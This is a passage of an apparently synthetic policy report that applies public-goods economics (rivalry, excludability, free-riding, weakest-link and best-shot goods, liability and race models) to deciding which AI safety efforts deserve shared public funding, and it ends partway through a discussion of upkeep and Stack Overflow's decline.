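# A public goods agenda for advanced AI: what to provide and how to start

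## What a public good is and why too little of it is made

In economics, a public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that suppliers cannot withhold from people who have not paid. Weather forecasts, national defence and basic scientific knowledge are standard examples. Markets tend to produce too little of these goods because firms earn nothing from users they cannot charge. Governments, charities and groups of users supply some of what the market leaves out, with mixed success.

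Some of the things that would make advanced AI safer or more useful are available to everyone once they exist. Any laboratory can read published safety research without having paid for it, and much the same goes for open test results, datasets and software libraries. A public goods agenda for AI is a plan for supplying such goods. It sets out which ones are worth having, how much of each is missing, who should provide it and who should pay. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, gives the basic economic reason for such a plan. Each company bears the cost of its own safety measures, while much of the benefit goes to everybody else, so the market may supply too little safety. The theory behind that argument is decades older than the present AI industry, and it explains more exactly how much is too little and when to expect the problem.

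### Rivalry and excludability

A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others. Bread is rival, but a weather forecast is not, because a million more people can listen to it without taking anything from the first listener. A good is excludable if its supplier can keep non-payers out at a reasonable cost. A cinema is excludable because it can turn away people without tickets, but the open sea is not, because nobody can fence it off. Combining these two properties gives four types of good.

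| | Non-payers can be kept out | Non-payers cannot easily be kept out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Use leaves less for others** | Private good: a loaf of bread | Common-pool resource: the fish in a lake |
| **Use leaves as much for others** | Club good: a film in a half-empty cinema | Public good: a weather forecast on the radio |

The two properties cause different problems. A supplier who cannot keep people out cannot collect the money to cover its costs. Non-rivalry makes charging wasteful even where it is possible. If a cinema with empty $12 seats turns away someone who would have paid $3, that person misses a film the cinema could have shown them at no extra cost. A club good has only this second problem, so its seller can stay in business, but a public good has both.

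Desmarais-Tremblay's *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods* traces the definition to Richard Musgrave, who first combined the two criteria, non-rivalry and non-excludability, in 1969 and drew the four-way table with Peggy Musgrave in 1973. Textbooks usually credit the American economist Paul Samuelson, but the paper notes that his 1954 definition rested on non-rivalry alone. A model behind a paid interface comes close to meeting Samuelson's definition because it is more or less non-rival, but it fails Musgrave's because the owner can refuse access.

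Both properties come in degrees, as the political scientists Vincent and Elinor Ostrom argued in the 1970s. A road is non-rival when empty but rival at rush hour. Excludability depends on technology and choice. A broadcaster can scramble its signal, and a laboratory that writes a safety test can publish it or sell it by subscription. A good can also be public within a group but closed to everyone else. If five laboratories share a set of tests that outsiders cannot access, the tests are a public good among the five but a club good for the world as a whole.

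A good can be public in this technical sense without serving "the public good", meaning the welfare of the community. Working instructions for a nerve agent, once posted online, are non-rival and non-excludable, but the community would be better off without them. Whether a good is public also doesn't depend on whether the government owns the provider. A seat on a state railway is a private good, while a weather forecast broadcast by a commercial radio station is a public good.

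Samuelson's first critics pointed to this gap. Hammond, in *The Economist as Social Physician*, recounts how Stephen Enke and Julius Margolis objected in 1955 that most of what governments provide, such as highways, hospitals, libraries and schools, does not fit the definition, since one more user can leave less for the rest. Samuelson agreed that his model was a polar case and that most real government functions blend the two extremes, but he added that a function with no trace of a public good in it deserved careful scrutiny. Musgrave had a further category for goods like school lunches and housing for the poor, which a community may decide to provide even though a market could sell them. James Buchanan, in *Which Goods Should Be Public*, treats what a community should supply through politics as a separate question, which the theory of public goods can help with but does not settle. If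 something is a public good, there is reason to expect that too little of it will be made. Whether a ministry should then produce it, pay someone else to, or leave it alone depends on how much each option would cost and how well it would work.

### How much is enough

People buy the right amount of a private good, such as bread, if they keep buying until the next loaf is worth no more to them than it costs. Each unit of a public good serves everybody at once, so its value is the sum of what it is worth to each person.

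The lecture notes *Public Goods and Private Goods* work this out for two flatmates, Cecil and Dorothy, who are choosing the size of their flat. Suppose that one more square metre adds $20 to the monthly rent, and is worth $12 to Cecil and $11 to Dorothy. Neither would pay for it alone. Together they value it at $23, so they should take it, and go on adding space until their combined valuation of the next metre has fallen to $20. In symbols, with G for the amount of the public good, MB for the marginal benefit (what one more unit is worth to a person) and MC for the marginal cost:

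MB₁(G) + MB₂(G) + … + MBₙ(G) = MC(G)

This is Samuelson's condition. His own version is slightly more general and sums each person's marginal rate of substitution, the amount of some private good that the person would give up for one more unit of the public good. Caillaud, in *Public goods*, shows that the general version reduces to the simple one when people's valuations of the public good do not change with their income. That assumption is tolerable for a small programme but poor for something like national defence. The rule also covers private goods as a special case, as Buchanan points out in *Pure and Impure Public Goods*. Your loaf is worth nothing to anyone else, so the sum contains only your own valuation, and the condition reduces to the ordinary market rule.

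Samuelson traced the theory to Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers of the previous 75 years. His 1954 paper added a complete set of conditions for the best outcome, but applying them requires everyone's true valuation, which people have reason to hide. If Cecil's share of the rent depends on what he says the extra metre is worth to him, he will understate its value. If somebody else is paying, he has reason to overstate it. Hammond notes that Samuelson thought this problem would prevent both the market and any scheme of voluntary payment from finding the best amount, and that he did not offer a working alternative.

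### Five laboratories and one set of tests

A small model shows how large the gap can get. In it, n identical laboratories all use the results of the same safety testing. G is total spending on testing, in millions of dollars, and each laboratory's benefit is a·ln(G), where a measures how much a laboratory values testing. The natural logarithm, ln, rises more and more slowly as G grows, so the tenth million spent adds less benefit than the second. Whoever buys a unit of testing pays 1 for it.

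A laboratory acting alone compares its own gain from one more unit, a/G, with the price of 1. It buys as long as a/G is above 1 and stops when G = a. Units that other laboratories have bought count towards G as much as its own, so the total is a however the laboratories split the cost.

Samuelson's condition adds up the gains of all n laboratories. The best total is where n·a/G = 1, which gives G = n·a.

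If a = $2 million, five laboratories acting alone supply a total of $2 million of testing, while the best total is $10 million. The additional $8 million of testing would raise their combined benefit by 5 × $2 million × ln(10/2), or about $16.1 million, so they forgo a net gain of about $8.1 million.

The gap widens with more laboratories. Fifty would still supply $2 million in total, because each considers only its own gain, while the best total would rise to $100 million. The ratio of one to n between the two totals comes from the logarithmic benefit curve, and another curve would give a different ratio. But as long as each extra unit is worth less than the one before and several laboratories benefit, laboratories deciding separately will supply less than the best total.

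### Free-riding, and who pays anyway

Suppose the five laboratories notice all this and agree to pay $2 million each. If one drops out, total spending on testing falls from $10 million to $8 million. The laboratory that leaves saves $2 million and loses 2 × ln(10/8), or about $0.45 million, in benefit. The other four have the same incentive, and if they all act on it, the agreement collapses. Benefiting from a good while leaving others to pay for it is called free-riding, and it can happen without anyone being malicious or mistaken.

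The free-rider argument is older than the term. Desmarais-Tremblay finds its first clear statement in English in a 1939 footnote by Musgrave, who reasoned that when many people share the cost of a service, one contributor who pays less barely changes the supply and provokes no reprisal, but if everyone does the same, the service shrinks. Buchanan brought the term "free rider" into public finance in 1964. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) extended the reasoning from taxes to groups of all kinds, asking how far it is in the individual interest of people with a common goal to contribute to it.

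Olson allowed for an important exception, which he called the privileged group, in which at least one member gains enough from the good to pay for it alone, whatever the others do. If one large laboratory in the model has a = $6 million and four small ones have a = $1 million each, the best total is still $10 million. The large laboratory now buys $6 million of testing by itself. The small ones free-ride, buying none, because another dollar of testing is worth only about 17 cents to each of them. Supply is three times what it was with five equal laboratories, but still $4 million below the best total. So a privileged group gets some of the good, often a lot of it, but can still get much less than the best amount.

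Blomquist and colleagues apply the idea to states. A great power might set and enforce AI safety standards for its own reasons and so benefit the rest of the world, though they warn that uncoordinated moves by several such powers could also contribute to a race between them. A country's or firm's membership of a privileged group can also change. Congleton (2015), in *The Logic of Collective Action and beyond*, argues that politics, technology and culture, as well as economics and group size, help determine how many privileged groups a society has. For example, a cheaper way of running the tests could lead a member of a group to pay for them when nobody in the group did before.

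*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) starts from the observation that people free-ride far less than the traditional theory predicts. Musgrave himself thought pure selfishness was as unrealistic an assumption as pure altruism.

The largest body of contrary evidence comes from Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for her work on commons. Many earlier theorists thought that users of a common-pool resource, such as a pasture or a fishery, would ruin it unless a government or a private owner took charge. Ostrom's group coded case studies from around the world, covering 44 groups of inshore fishers and 47 irrigation systems. Of the 25 irrigation systems that farmers ran themselves, 18 performed well. No government managed any of the fishing groups, yet 33 of the 44 had informal rules about who could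 fish where and how. The other 11 had no organisation at all, so users often govern themselves, but not always.

Her laboratory experiments help to explain the difference. Eight people could each put tokens into a safe investment or into a shared resource that paid less as more people used it. The group would have earned the most by putting 36 tokens into the resource. Theory predicted that they would put in 64, and people who could not talk to one another put in even more. When they could talk, overuse fell, even though they had no way to enforce promises. Nobel Prize's *Popular information* singles out another finding, that many people will spend their own money to punish free-riders. Outside the laboratory, long-lived commons had clear boundaries, monitors who answered to the users, penalties that started low and rose with repeated offences, and rules that most users had a say in.

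A fishery is a common-pool resource, which tends to be overused, whereas a public good tends to be undersupplied. The comparison is still useful because it is hard to exclude people from either, and because writing and policing the rules of a commons benefits every user, including those who don't help. Five laboratories that know one another, meet regularly and can see who has paid are rather like Ostrom's irrigators, and the model probably exaggerates how badly they would do. Thousands of strangers who download a free software library are more like the silent subjects in the experiment. Even where members cooperate, outside money may displace some of what they would have paid anyway (crowding out), so that total funding rises by less than the amount given.

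### How contributions combine

Contributions to a public good often don't simply add together, although everything so far assumes that they do. Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) set out three rules for how individual contributions determine the amount everyone enjoys, and the economist Scott Barrett later applied them to global goods.

A summed good depends on the total of all contributions, as with donations to a relief fund. A weakest-link good depends on the smallest contribution. If each landowner on a low island maintains a stretch of the sea wall, the water comes in at the lowest stretch. A best-shot good depends on the largest contribution. Once one team has found a vaccine that works, other teams' less successful efforts add little.

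Take three contributors who put in 9, 5 and 1 units.

| Rule | Level of the good at 9, 5, 1 | One more unit from the smallest (9, 5, 2) | One more unit from the largest (10, 5, 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summed | 15 | 16 | 16 |
| Weakest-link | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Best-shot | 9 | 9 | 10 |

The same 15 units of effort produce a summed good at level 15, a weakest-link good at level 1 or a best-shot good at level 9. For a summed good, a funder with one extra unit can raise the level by giving that unit to any contributor. For a weakest-link good, the extra unit helps only if it goes to the smallest contributor, and the 12 units that the other two have put in above level 1 achieve nothing for now. Shifting 4 units from the largest contributor to the smallest would raise the level from 1 to 5 without any extra effort. For a best-shot good, an extra unit given to the smallest contributor would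 not raise the level. AI has plausible examples of each type: hours of routine testing roughly add up, a thief who wants one of several similar models will target the laboratory with the worst security, and the best published solution to a technical safety problem serves everyone.

The rules also change the incentive to contribute. Hirshleifer found that underprovision is much milder under the weakest-link rule than under the summed one, and worse under best-shot. Suppose the five identical laboratories must each meet a security standard, and only the lowest level among them counts. A laboratory that moves up together with the others gains a/G for each unit and pays 1, so it is willing to go as far as G = a, or $2 million. For the group as a whole, the benefits and the costs are both five times as large, so the best level is the same $2 million each. Nobody can free-ride, because a laboratory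 that slacks lowers the level for itself too. Hirshleifer used this to explain why disasters bring out so much unselfish behaviour, because the weakest-link rule comes close to applying when survival may depend on each person's doing their duty.

No laboratory gains by raising its spending first. If all five spend $0.5 million and one goes up to $1 million, it spends an extra half a million dollars without raising the lowest level. Any common level up to $2 million, however low, can therefore persist. Each laboratory needs assurance that the others will also spend more, and a subsidy has no effect on the lowest level if even one laboratory stays where it was.

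Under the best-shot rule, it is efficient for one laboratory to spend $10 million and the other four to spend nothing. Left alone, one laboratory spends only $2 million. In this model that shortfall is no bigger than in the summed case, so the model does not reproduce the second half of Hirshleifer's result. It does show how extra trouble could arise, because every laboratory would rather another did the work, and if two go ahead, the smaller effort is wasted.

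Harrison and Hirshleifer tested the predictions in the laboratory, and the results matched the theory under all three rules, with the least free-riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under best-shot. But their players moved in sequence, so the second could see what the first had done. This removed much of the doubt about whether others would follow, and that doubt is what keeps a weakest-link group stuck. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the temptation to free-ride than about a group's ability to raise its contributions together from a low level.

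Real goods are rarely at these extremes. Good security at one laboratory still has some value when security at another is bad, and a second-best research result usually has some use. Cornes (2007), in *Weak Links, Good Shots*, analyses the cases in between, which economists call weaker-link and better-shot goods. Under a weaker-link rule, the smallest contributions count most, but the others count too. This matters for the assurance problem because his model then has a single equilibrium, whereas the strict weakest-link rule allows many. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) applies the same two cases to cooperation between countries that it assumes start out identical. For weaker-link goods, it finds arrangements that countries would keep to without an outside enforcer and that leave them better off than if each simply chose its own best response to the others.

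## Deciding which AI goods belong on the list

"AI safety" is too loose a term to classify as a public or private good. People use it for a world in which no AI system causes a disaster, for a published method of detecting models that deceive their users, and for the engineers who run the checks. The first two are public goods, but an engineer's time is a private good, because two employers cannot both use the same hours. A ministry that funds "AI safety" as a single item may pay for things that firms would have bought anyway and miss things that nobody else will supply.

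### Four steps

Anyone drawing up a list can take each candidate through the same steps.

1. Name the outcome, meaning what people would have, or would escape, if the effort succeeded.
2. List the tools and inputs that help to bring it about, and keep them apart from the outcome.
3. Ask of the outcome, and then of each tool, whether one person's use leaves less for others and whether a supplier could keep non-payers out at a reasonable cost.
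4. Work out whose efforts set the level: everybody's together, mainly the weakest contributor's, or the best one's.

Blomquist and colleagues separate a core good from its tools in much the same way when they compare AI with climate, peace and health. For pandemics, the core good is a set of conditions that support human health, and the tools include medical knowledge and early-warning systems. The same distinction helps with vaccines. A dose is a private good, because two people can't use the same dose and a clinic can refuse to give it. The end of an epidemic benefits everyone, including people who turned the vaccine down. A government that buys doses is therefore paying for a private good to get a public one, and it can judge the purchase by how far the epidemic recedes.

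At the third step, the type of an information good depends on what its owner does with it, so the right entry is often "public if released, club if not". Getting the owner to release it then becomes part of the work.

### Ten candidates

| Candidate | Does use leave less for others? | Can a supplier keep non-payers out? | Type of good | Whose efforts set the level | Place on the list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
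| Low risk of catastrophe | No | No | Public | Mainly the least careful developer's | The outcome that the tools serve |
| Safety knowledge | No | Not once published | Public | The best result for a single problem, the total for a body of evidence | Yes |
| Evaluation tools | No, but a test loses value if its questions leak | By choice | Public if published, club if sold | The total, as more tests cover more risks | Yes |
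| Incident reports | No | By choice | Public if published, club if only members see them | The total | Yes |
| Standards | No, and more users often make a standard more useful | By charging for the text | Public if free, club if sold | The best text, then the slowest adopters | Yes |
| Open data | No | Not once released | Public | The total | Yes |
| Open weights | Not for the file, but yes for the hardware that runs it | Not once released | Public | The best model released | Case by case, because of misuse |
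| Patched open-source software | No | No | Public | The best fix, then the slowest installers | Yes |
| Computing power | Yes | Yes | Private | The total | Only as an input |
| Paid access to a frontier model | Hardly, until the hardware is busy | Yes | Club | The best model on sale | No, unless there is another reason |

A candidate gets its own line on the list if it is a public good, or would become one if released, and more of it would help bring about the outcome. Private inputs go under the goods they help produce.

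Low risk of catastrophe passes both tests easily, since nobody can withhold it from a country that did nothing to bring it about. It is less obvious whose efforts determine its level. Blomquist and colleagues put basic safety capabilities under the weakest-link rule, because unsafe development in any one place could endanger everybody, but some arithmetic suggests a softer version. Suppose that four developers each have a 0.5% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, that a fifth has a 5% chance, and that the chances are independent. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.995⁴ × 0.95, or about 6.9%. Eliminating the first four developers' risk entirely would lower it to 5%, while merely halving the fifth's would lower it to about 4.4%. The riskiest developer therefore matters most, but the others matter too, which makes this a weaker-link good. An agenda that supports only the developers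 who volunteer for help will probably miss the riskiest one.

Computing power is rival and excludable, so it is not a public good. A processor that spends an hour on one laboratory's job cannot spend the same hour on another's, and the owner can keep people out by refusing them an account. This is true even if the owner is a ministry that charges nothing. Public compute, which is computing power that a public body pays for or allocates and opens to outside users, is therefore a private good. Blomquist and colleagues class research funding and specialised talent as rival and excludable too.

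A government can still have good reason to buy compute. A researcher who uses public compute to build a safety test and publishes it has turned a private input into a public good. A start-up that uses the same hours to train a product for sale doesn't create a public good, though a government may want to help start-ups for other reasons. The people who allocate the hours should therefore ask what each applicant will release. *Public AI*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, recommends a similar approach called conditional computing, which attaches public-interest conditions to the use of public machines.

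Paid access to a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, is a club good, though it becomes rival when the hardware is busy. The owner can refuse people who don't pay and cover its costs from sales, so the free-rider argument doesn't apply. A government might still want schools or clinics to have access, for the sort of reason Musgrave gave for school lunches, but it should argue for that directly.

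An owner who releases a model's weights can no longer refuse anyone access to them. Anybody, including an attacker, can copy the file, although running it still takes hardware, which is rival. The four steps show only that the file is a public good in the technical sense, so whoever draws up the list has to decide separately whether the world is better off with it.

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) counts 58 AI standards from the main international standards bodies in 2022 and 117 by the middle of 2024. Over the same period, basic terms such as fairness, safety and transparency still had no agreed definition. Paying people to reconcile the existing standards would probably help, whereas funding another rival one could make matters worse. Open-source software also needs work after the initial good is produced, because one good fix is enough for everybody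 but protects only the machines on which somebody installs it.

### How others have drawn the list

In March 2025, Blomquist and colleagues published the fullest attempt so far to apply the theory to AI. The sixteen authors, from institutes in Britain, China, the United States and elsewhere, offer research questions rather than policies and warn that not all of them agree with every point. They collected seven ways of describing what the global public good in AI might be. Four came from international statements, and participants in a December 2024 workshop added human agency, a safety knowledge commons and beneficial AI systems. The right-hand column below is this report's assessment using the four steps, not that of Blomquist and colleagues.

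| Framing | Good at its core | Result of the four steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical safety | Safe and controllable AI systems | An outcome, with testing and verification methods as its tools |
| Scientific understanding | Shared knowledge of what AI can do and what it risks | A tool, and a public good once published |
| Governance capabilities | Effective systems for governing AI | Know-how is public, but trained officials are a rival input |
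| Development infrastructure | Fair capacity to develop AI | Mostly rival and excludable inputs |
| Human agency | Human autonomy and dignity | An outcome |
| Safety knowledge commons | Collective expertise in AI safety | Published findings are public, but experts' time is not |
| Beneficial AI systems | AI that serves humanity's interests | Public or club, depending on how the owner releases it |

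The paper finds features of non-excludability in all seven goods, which is too generous. For development infrastructure, it says that development resources are openly accessible. But open access is a policy somebody would have to adopt, and the owners of chips and models can refuse people access today. The paper partly concedes this elsewhere, noting that the tools for producing safety may be rival or excludable even if safety itself is neither.

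The paper also divides the field into three layers. The technical layer includes the basic safety and reliability of AI systems, along with open testing tools and protocols. The knowledge layer includes scientific understanding and governance know-how, although the paper leaves open whether these are public goods in their own right or tools for producing safety. The institutional layer includes governance frameworks, incident-response protocols and other practices that one country can copy from another. The layers are useful for spotting omissions, such as a list made up entirely of software, which has nothing from the institutional layer. But an item's layer does not determine whether it is a public good. A published incident protocol and the staff who know how to run it are both institutional, but only the protocol is non-rival.

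Blomquist and colleagues observe that nuclear, aviation and food safety all developed through national or regional rules before international ones, which should encourage a ministry acting alone. They think AI could follow the same route, with the added advantage that identifiable authorities would remain responsible along the way.

The international statements are shorter and use the term "public good" less carefully. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together senior scientists from China and the West, called AI safety a global public good that deserved public and private investment (IDAIS, 2023). The group repeated the phrase in Venice in September 2024, and its *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) justifies it on the grounds that the risks are global. The signatories wanted governments to make agreements on emergency preparedness,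 set up a framework that requires developers to show that their systems are safe, and fund independent research on safety and verification.

Published versions of the Venice statement differ on funding, so anyone quoting it should check the wording. In the copy held by AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents, the funds would grow to "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research and development. The version Gardels printed in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* sets the target at one third. Both targets are large, but only the second is specific enough for a treasury to budget for.

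Two weeks after the Venice statement, 21 researchers and policy experts signed *The Manhattan Declaration on Inclusive Global Scientific Understanding of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) at the United Nations, the Montreal institute Mila reported. The third of its ten points is about fostering AI itself as a global public good, with better health and education among the aims. Blomquist and colleagues classify the declaration under scientific knowledge, which fits its title and opening call for research cooperation, but the signatories applied the phrase "global public good" to AI. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, reporting the same month, used the phrase more narrowly, for pooled scientific knowledge. It also proposed a fund to supply shared computing resources, datasets and a repository of models, mainly for countries that cannot obtain them otherwise. Its members thought it unrealistic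 to promise computing power that even the richest countries and companies struggle to get.

The Public AI Network (2024) starts instead by asking who should control AI and who should be able to use it. It defines public AI by three features. Public access means that everybody can use essential capabilities free or at cost. Public accountability means that the public has ultimate control over how developers build and run the systems. Permanent public goods require lasting funding and protection against private capture. *Public AI* instead defines public AI by its public attributes, functions and control, and treats publicness as a matter of degree, with six levels between a commercial service with some public attributes and a fully public system. This scale is easier to apply, because nearly every public project buys its chips from a private company, but the Network's three features are more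 useful to a funder deciding what to insist on in a grant agreement.

These lists conflict on several points. The Network wants public goods at every layer of AI development, including computing power, while Blomquist and colleagues class computing power as rival and excludable. The economists' categories support Blomquist and colleagues here. A service that charges at cost can also exclude people who don't pay, so it may be public in the Network's sense and still be a club good.

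*Public AI* and IDAIS disagree more deeply about models. *Public AI* recommends permanently open models as close to the frontier as possible, whereas IDAIS wants an eventual international regime to prevent the development of models that could pose global catastrophic risks. These proposals are compatible only while no model near the frontier poses such risks, or if someone sets the threshold at which models become dangerous. The Network also doubts that regulators can keep up and would rather build alternatives, while IDAIS wants governments to require developers to test their systems.

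For drawing up a list, IDAIS has the best statement of the outcome, and the UN body has the best example of a tool that countries should pay for jointly. The Network's definition is more useful later, for deciding how to run a good already on the list.

### Making developers pay for their own hazards

Blomquist and colleagues raise an objection to their own framing. They think it reasonable that public debate tends to hold advanced AI developers and leading states responsible for safety. If safety becomes a good that belongs to everybody, no one may end up responsible for providing it. Public funding raises another objection. Few people would want taxpayers to buy a chemical plant's valves on the ground that clean air is a public good. Similarly, a developer chooses to build a hazardous system and keeps the revenue, so if the state pays for the tests and repairs, it subsidises the hazard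 and gives the developer less reason to pick a safer design.

The valves are a fair comparison, and they also suggest the answer. Clean air is a public good, but a leak is an external cost, meaning a harm the plant imposes on people outside its business. The usual remedy is to make the plant bear that cost through the courts or rules. *Responsible AI development as a collective action problem*, the abstract of a talk, argues that in most markets customers, liability law and regulation normally keep firms from cutting corners on safety in the way people fear AI developers will. A collective action problem arises when those pressures are too weak, for instance because buyers cannot tell a safe product from an unsafe one.

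Several proposals would strengthen the pressure on AI developers. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, argues that developers of frontier AI should be strictly liable for the damage they cause, much as someone who keeps a tiger or blasts with dynamite must pay for injuries even after taking reasonable care. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues for wider duties of care because a general-purpose model's capabilities can make it dangerous, whatever its maker intended it for. The EU AI Act already goes some way in this direction by basing the obligations of providers of the most powerful models on computing thresholds and capability assessments, as well as on how customers use the models.

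Liability would not remove the need for shared provision, however. In the earlier model, five laboratories each value shared testing at a = $2 million and together buy only $2 million of it. Suppose their systems also endanger outsiders, whose stake in the testing follows the same curve and adds another $2 million for each laboratory. Counting everybody, the best total is 5 × $4 million, or $20 million. A perfect liability rule makes each laboratory pay for the harm its own systems do to outsiders, so the value of a rises to $4 million, and so does total spending. Testing doubles but is still only a fifth of the best amount, because liability does not reward a laboratory for what its testing is worth to the other four.

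Liability also deters too little when the harm exceeds what the firm can pay. A company worth $10 billion that causes $100 billion of damage can pay for only a tenth of it. A precaution that lowers the chance of such a disaster by one percentage point is worth $1 billion to society but saves the company only $100 million in expected damages, so the company may decline it if it costs $200 million. Rules that apply before any harm occurs can fill some of this gap. But regulators need to know which precautions work and how to check a developer's claims, and that knowledge is a public good. Courts need the same knowledge to decide whether a developer took reasonable care.

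The fifth step, then, is to ask whether one firm could prevent the harm by itself, and whether a rule or a court could make it do so. If both are true, the firm should pay. Shared provision should cover knowledge and defences whose benefits no single firm can capture. Blomquist and colleagues make the related point that an international agreement is wasted effort where individual organisations can deal with the problem themselves. IDAIS combines the two approaches, calling safety a global public good while expecting developers to prove that their own systems are safe.

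The objection is therefore a good reason to avoid the slogan that AI safety is a public good, but it doesn't justify leaving published research or shared tests off the list. A government that would rather not regulate could still use the language of shared responsibility as an excuse, and developers who expect to have to share their safety research may do less of it. Nobody seems to have measured whether the slogan has either effect, and Blomquist and colleagues list people's reactions to it among their open questions. Until somebody does, it is safer for an agenda to say who is responsible for each item.

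### A borderline case

The tests a developer runs before releasing a model are hard to classify because they benefit both the developer and everyone else. They are easier to classify when divided into the method, a run of that method on a particular model, the results, and an outside check on the results.

Suppose that a good method for detecting some dangerous ability costs $10 million to develop and $1 million to run on one model. Five developers would spend $55 million in total if each invented its own method, but only $15 million if they shared one. Once published, the method is non-rival, so it belongs on the list. Each run tests one developer's product and helps that developer prevent harm it would otherwise cause, so the developer should pay for it. If a ministry covered the whole $15 million, a third of the money would go to costs that the developers should bear. The ministry could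 also fund the method through a $2 million levy on each developer rather than out of taxes. Each developer would then pay $3 million in total instead of $11 million.

Requiring developers to run the tests would work better than subsidizing the tests, because the risk of catastrophe depends mainly on the least careful developer, who is also the least likely to apply for a grant. IDAIS calls on states to require regular testing, backed by independent audits before release, by auditors with access to the developer's staff, systems and records. An auditor's hours are rival, and the developer can pay for them. But an auditor chosen and paid by the developer has a reason to be lenient, so a public body could collect the fee and appoint the auditor.

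The test results are the hardest part to assign. They are non-rival, and a finding that a safeguard fails would help every other developer that relies on that safeguard. But the firm that paid for the test has reasons to keep bad results to itself, and publishing full details could help an attacker. A sensible division would give the regulator the full results and everyone else the general lesson. *Catastrophic Liability* is more optimistic about voluntary disclosure. It draws on cases from nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity to argue that thorough documentation reduces a responsible developer's exposure to lawsuits. If that holds for AI, developers with good results have a private reason to publish them, but those with bad results still need an outside incentive or a requirement to do so.

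Ball (2025) instead proposes that private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, certify developers that choose to take part. Certified developers would be protected from tort liability (the duty to compensate people they have wrongfully harmed) when customers misuse their models, which gives them a reason to pay for certification themselves. But if misuse of a certified model still causes harm, the victims, or whoever compensates them, would bear more of the cost. A government that adopted the scheme would need to spend more on the shared methods behind certification, because the tests would have to prevent harm that the threat of a lawsuit might otherwise have deterred.

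## Estimating how much is missing

A good can meet every criterion for the list and still need no extra money, because enough of it already exists. Whoever draws up the agenda therefore has to estimate how far the supply of each good falls short. It also helps to know the cause of each shortfall, since a remedy for one cause may not fix another.

The simplest cause is that developers cannot capture the benefits of what they make. In the earlier model of five laboratories, this alone held spending on shared testing to a fifth of the best total. This problem should affect some kinds of work much more than others. A filter that makes a chatbot more reliable helps sell the chatbot, so the developer has reason to pay for it. Nobody has much reason to write a report that a popular safety method has failed, because the report mostly saves other people's time.

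### Races that punish caution

Developers may also skimp on precautions for their own products, because precautions take time and a rival may finish first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the standard model of this, in which n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

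A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if anybody causes a disaster, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. μ determines how much skill matters. Dropping all precautions adds one point to a team's score, which can outweigh any difference in skill when μ is below 1 but matters less when μ is 10.

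Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all choose the same s. Each then wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s·e to it. The price is an extra risk of ε in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. Gain and loss balance when s·e/μ = 1/n, which gives

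s = μ/(e·n)

or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. Extra rivals lower s because each team is less likely to win, and so loses less by making its own victory dangerous.

The paper also solves the cases in which teams know their own capability or everybody's. Its formulas give these risks of disaster when μ = 2 and e = 1:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
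| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge adds to the danger because a team that knows it is weak will take more risks. When every team's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, and its safety equals its lead over the second team divided by e. At e = 1, a leader who is ahead by 0.3 runs a 70% risk, and closer races are more dangerous. Reducing enmity to e = 0.5 lowers the three figures for five teams to 20%, 44% and 45%.

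More rivals don't always increase the risk. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters enough, only weak teams take safety risks, and a weak team seldom wins in a large field. At e = 0.5 and μ = 4, the risk is about 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. A later model in *To regulate or not* (2019) supports the more usual result that risk rises with the number of teams, because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe team, which then wins.

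In the model, the dangerous information is about who is ahead, so the table's warning applies, if to anything, to public rankings of capability, not to published safety research. A published safety method makes precautions easier to take, an effect the model leaves out. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy can destroy the trust that teams need to reach an agreement.

The model has a single race with one winner and no customers, courts or regulators, so its percentages are not forecasts. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses richer inputs for three companies, including a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed and about 40% if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. In every case it reports, removing the contest first closes most of the gap between racing and coordinating. Its inputs are also judgments from a scenario.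 The models are more useful for finding remedies than for measuring the danger, and a research grant cannot buy most of those remedies, such as mergers and agreements.

### Upkeep, and resources that AI use drains

Maintenance suffers from free-riding and a lack of credit. Writing a new software library or test may lead to a publication or a better job, but keeping it working for the next ten years often leads to neither. The work also falls on few people. *The Supply and Demand Side Economic Value of Open Source Software* (2024), a summary of research by Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou, reports that about 3,000 programmers generate 96% of the value that firms get from widely used open-source code. Paying each of them $150,000 a year would cost $450 million annually, though employers presumably pay many of them already.

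AI can also shrink a shared resource that used to maintain itself. Weekly posts on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers, fell from about 60,000 to 40,000 within six months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. But activity had been falling since 2016, so simply comparing posts before and after the release would overstate ChatGPT's effect.

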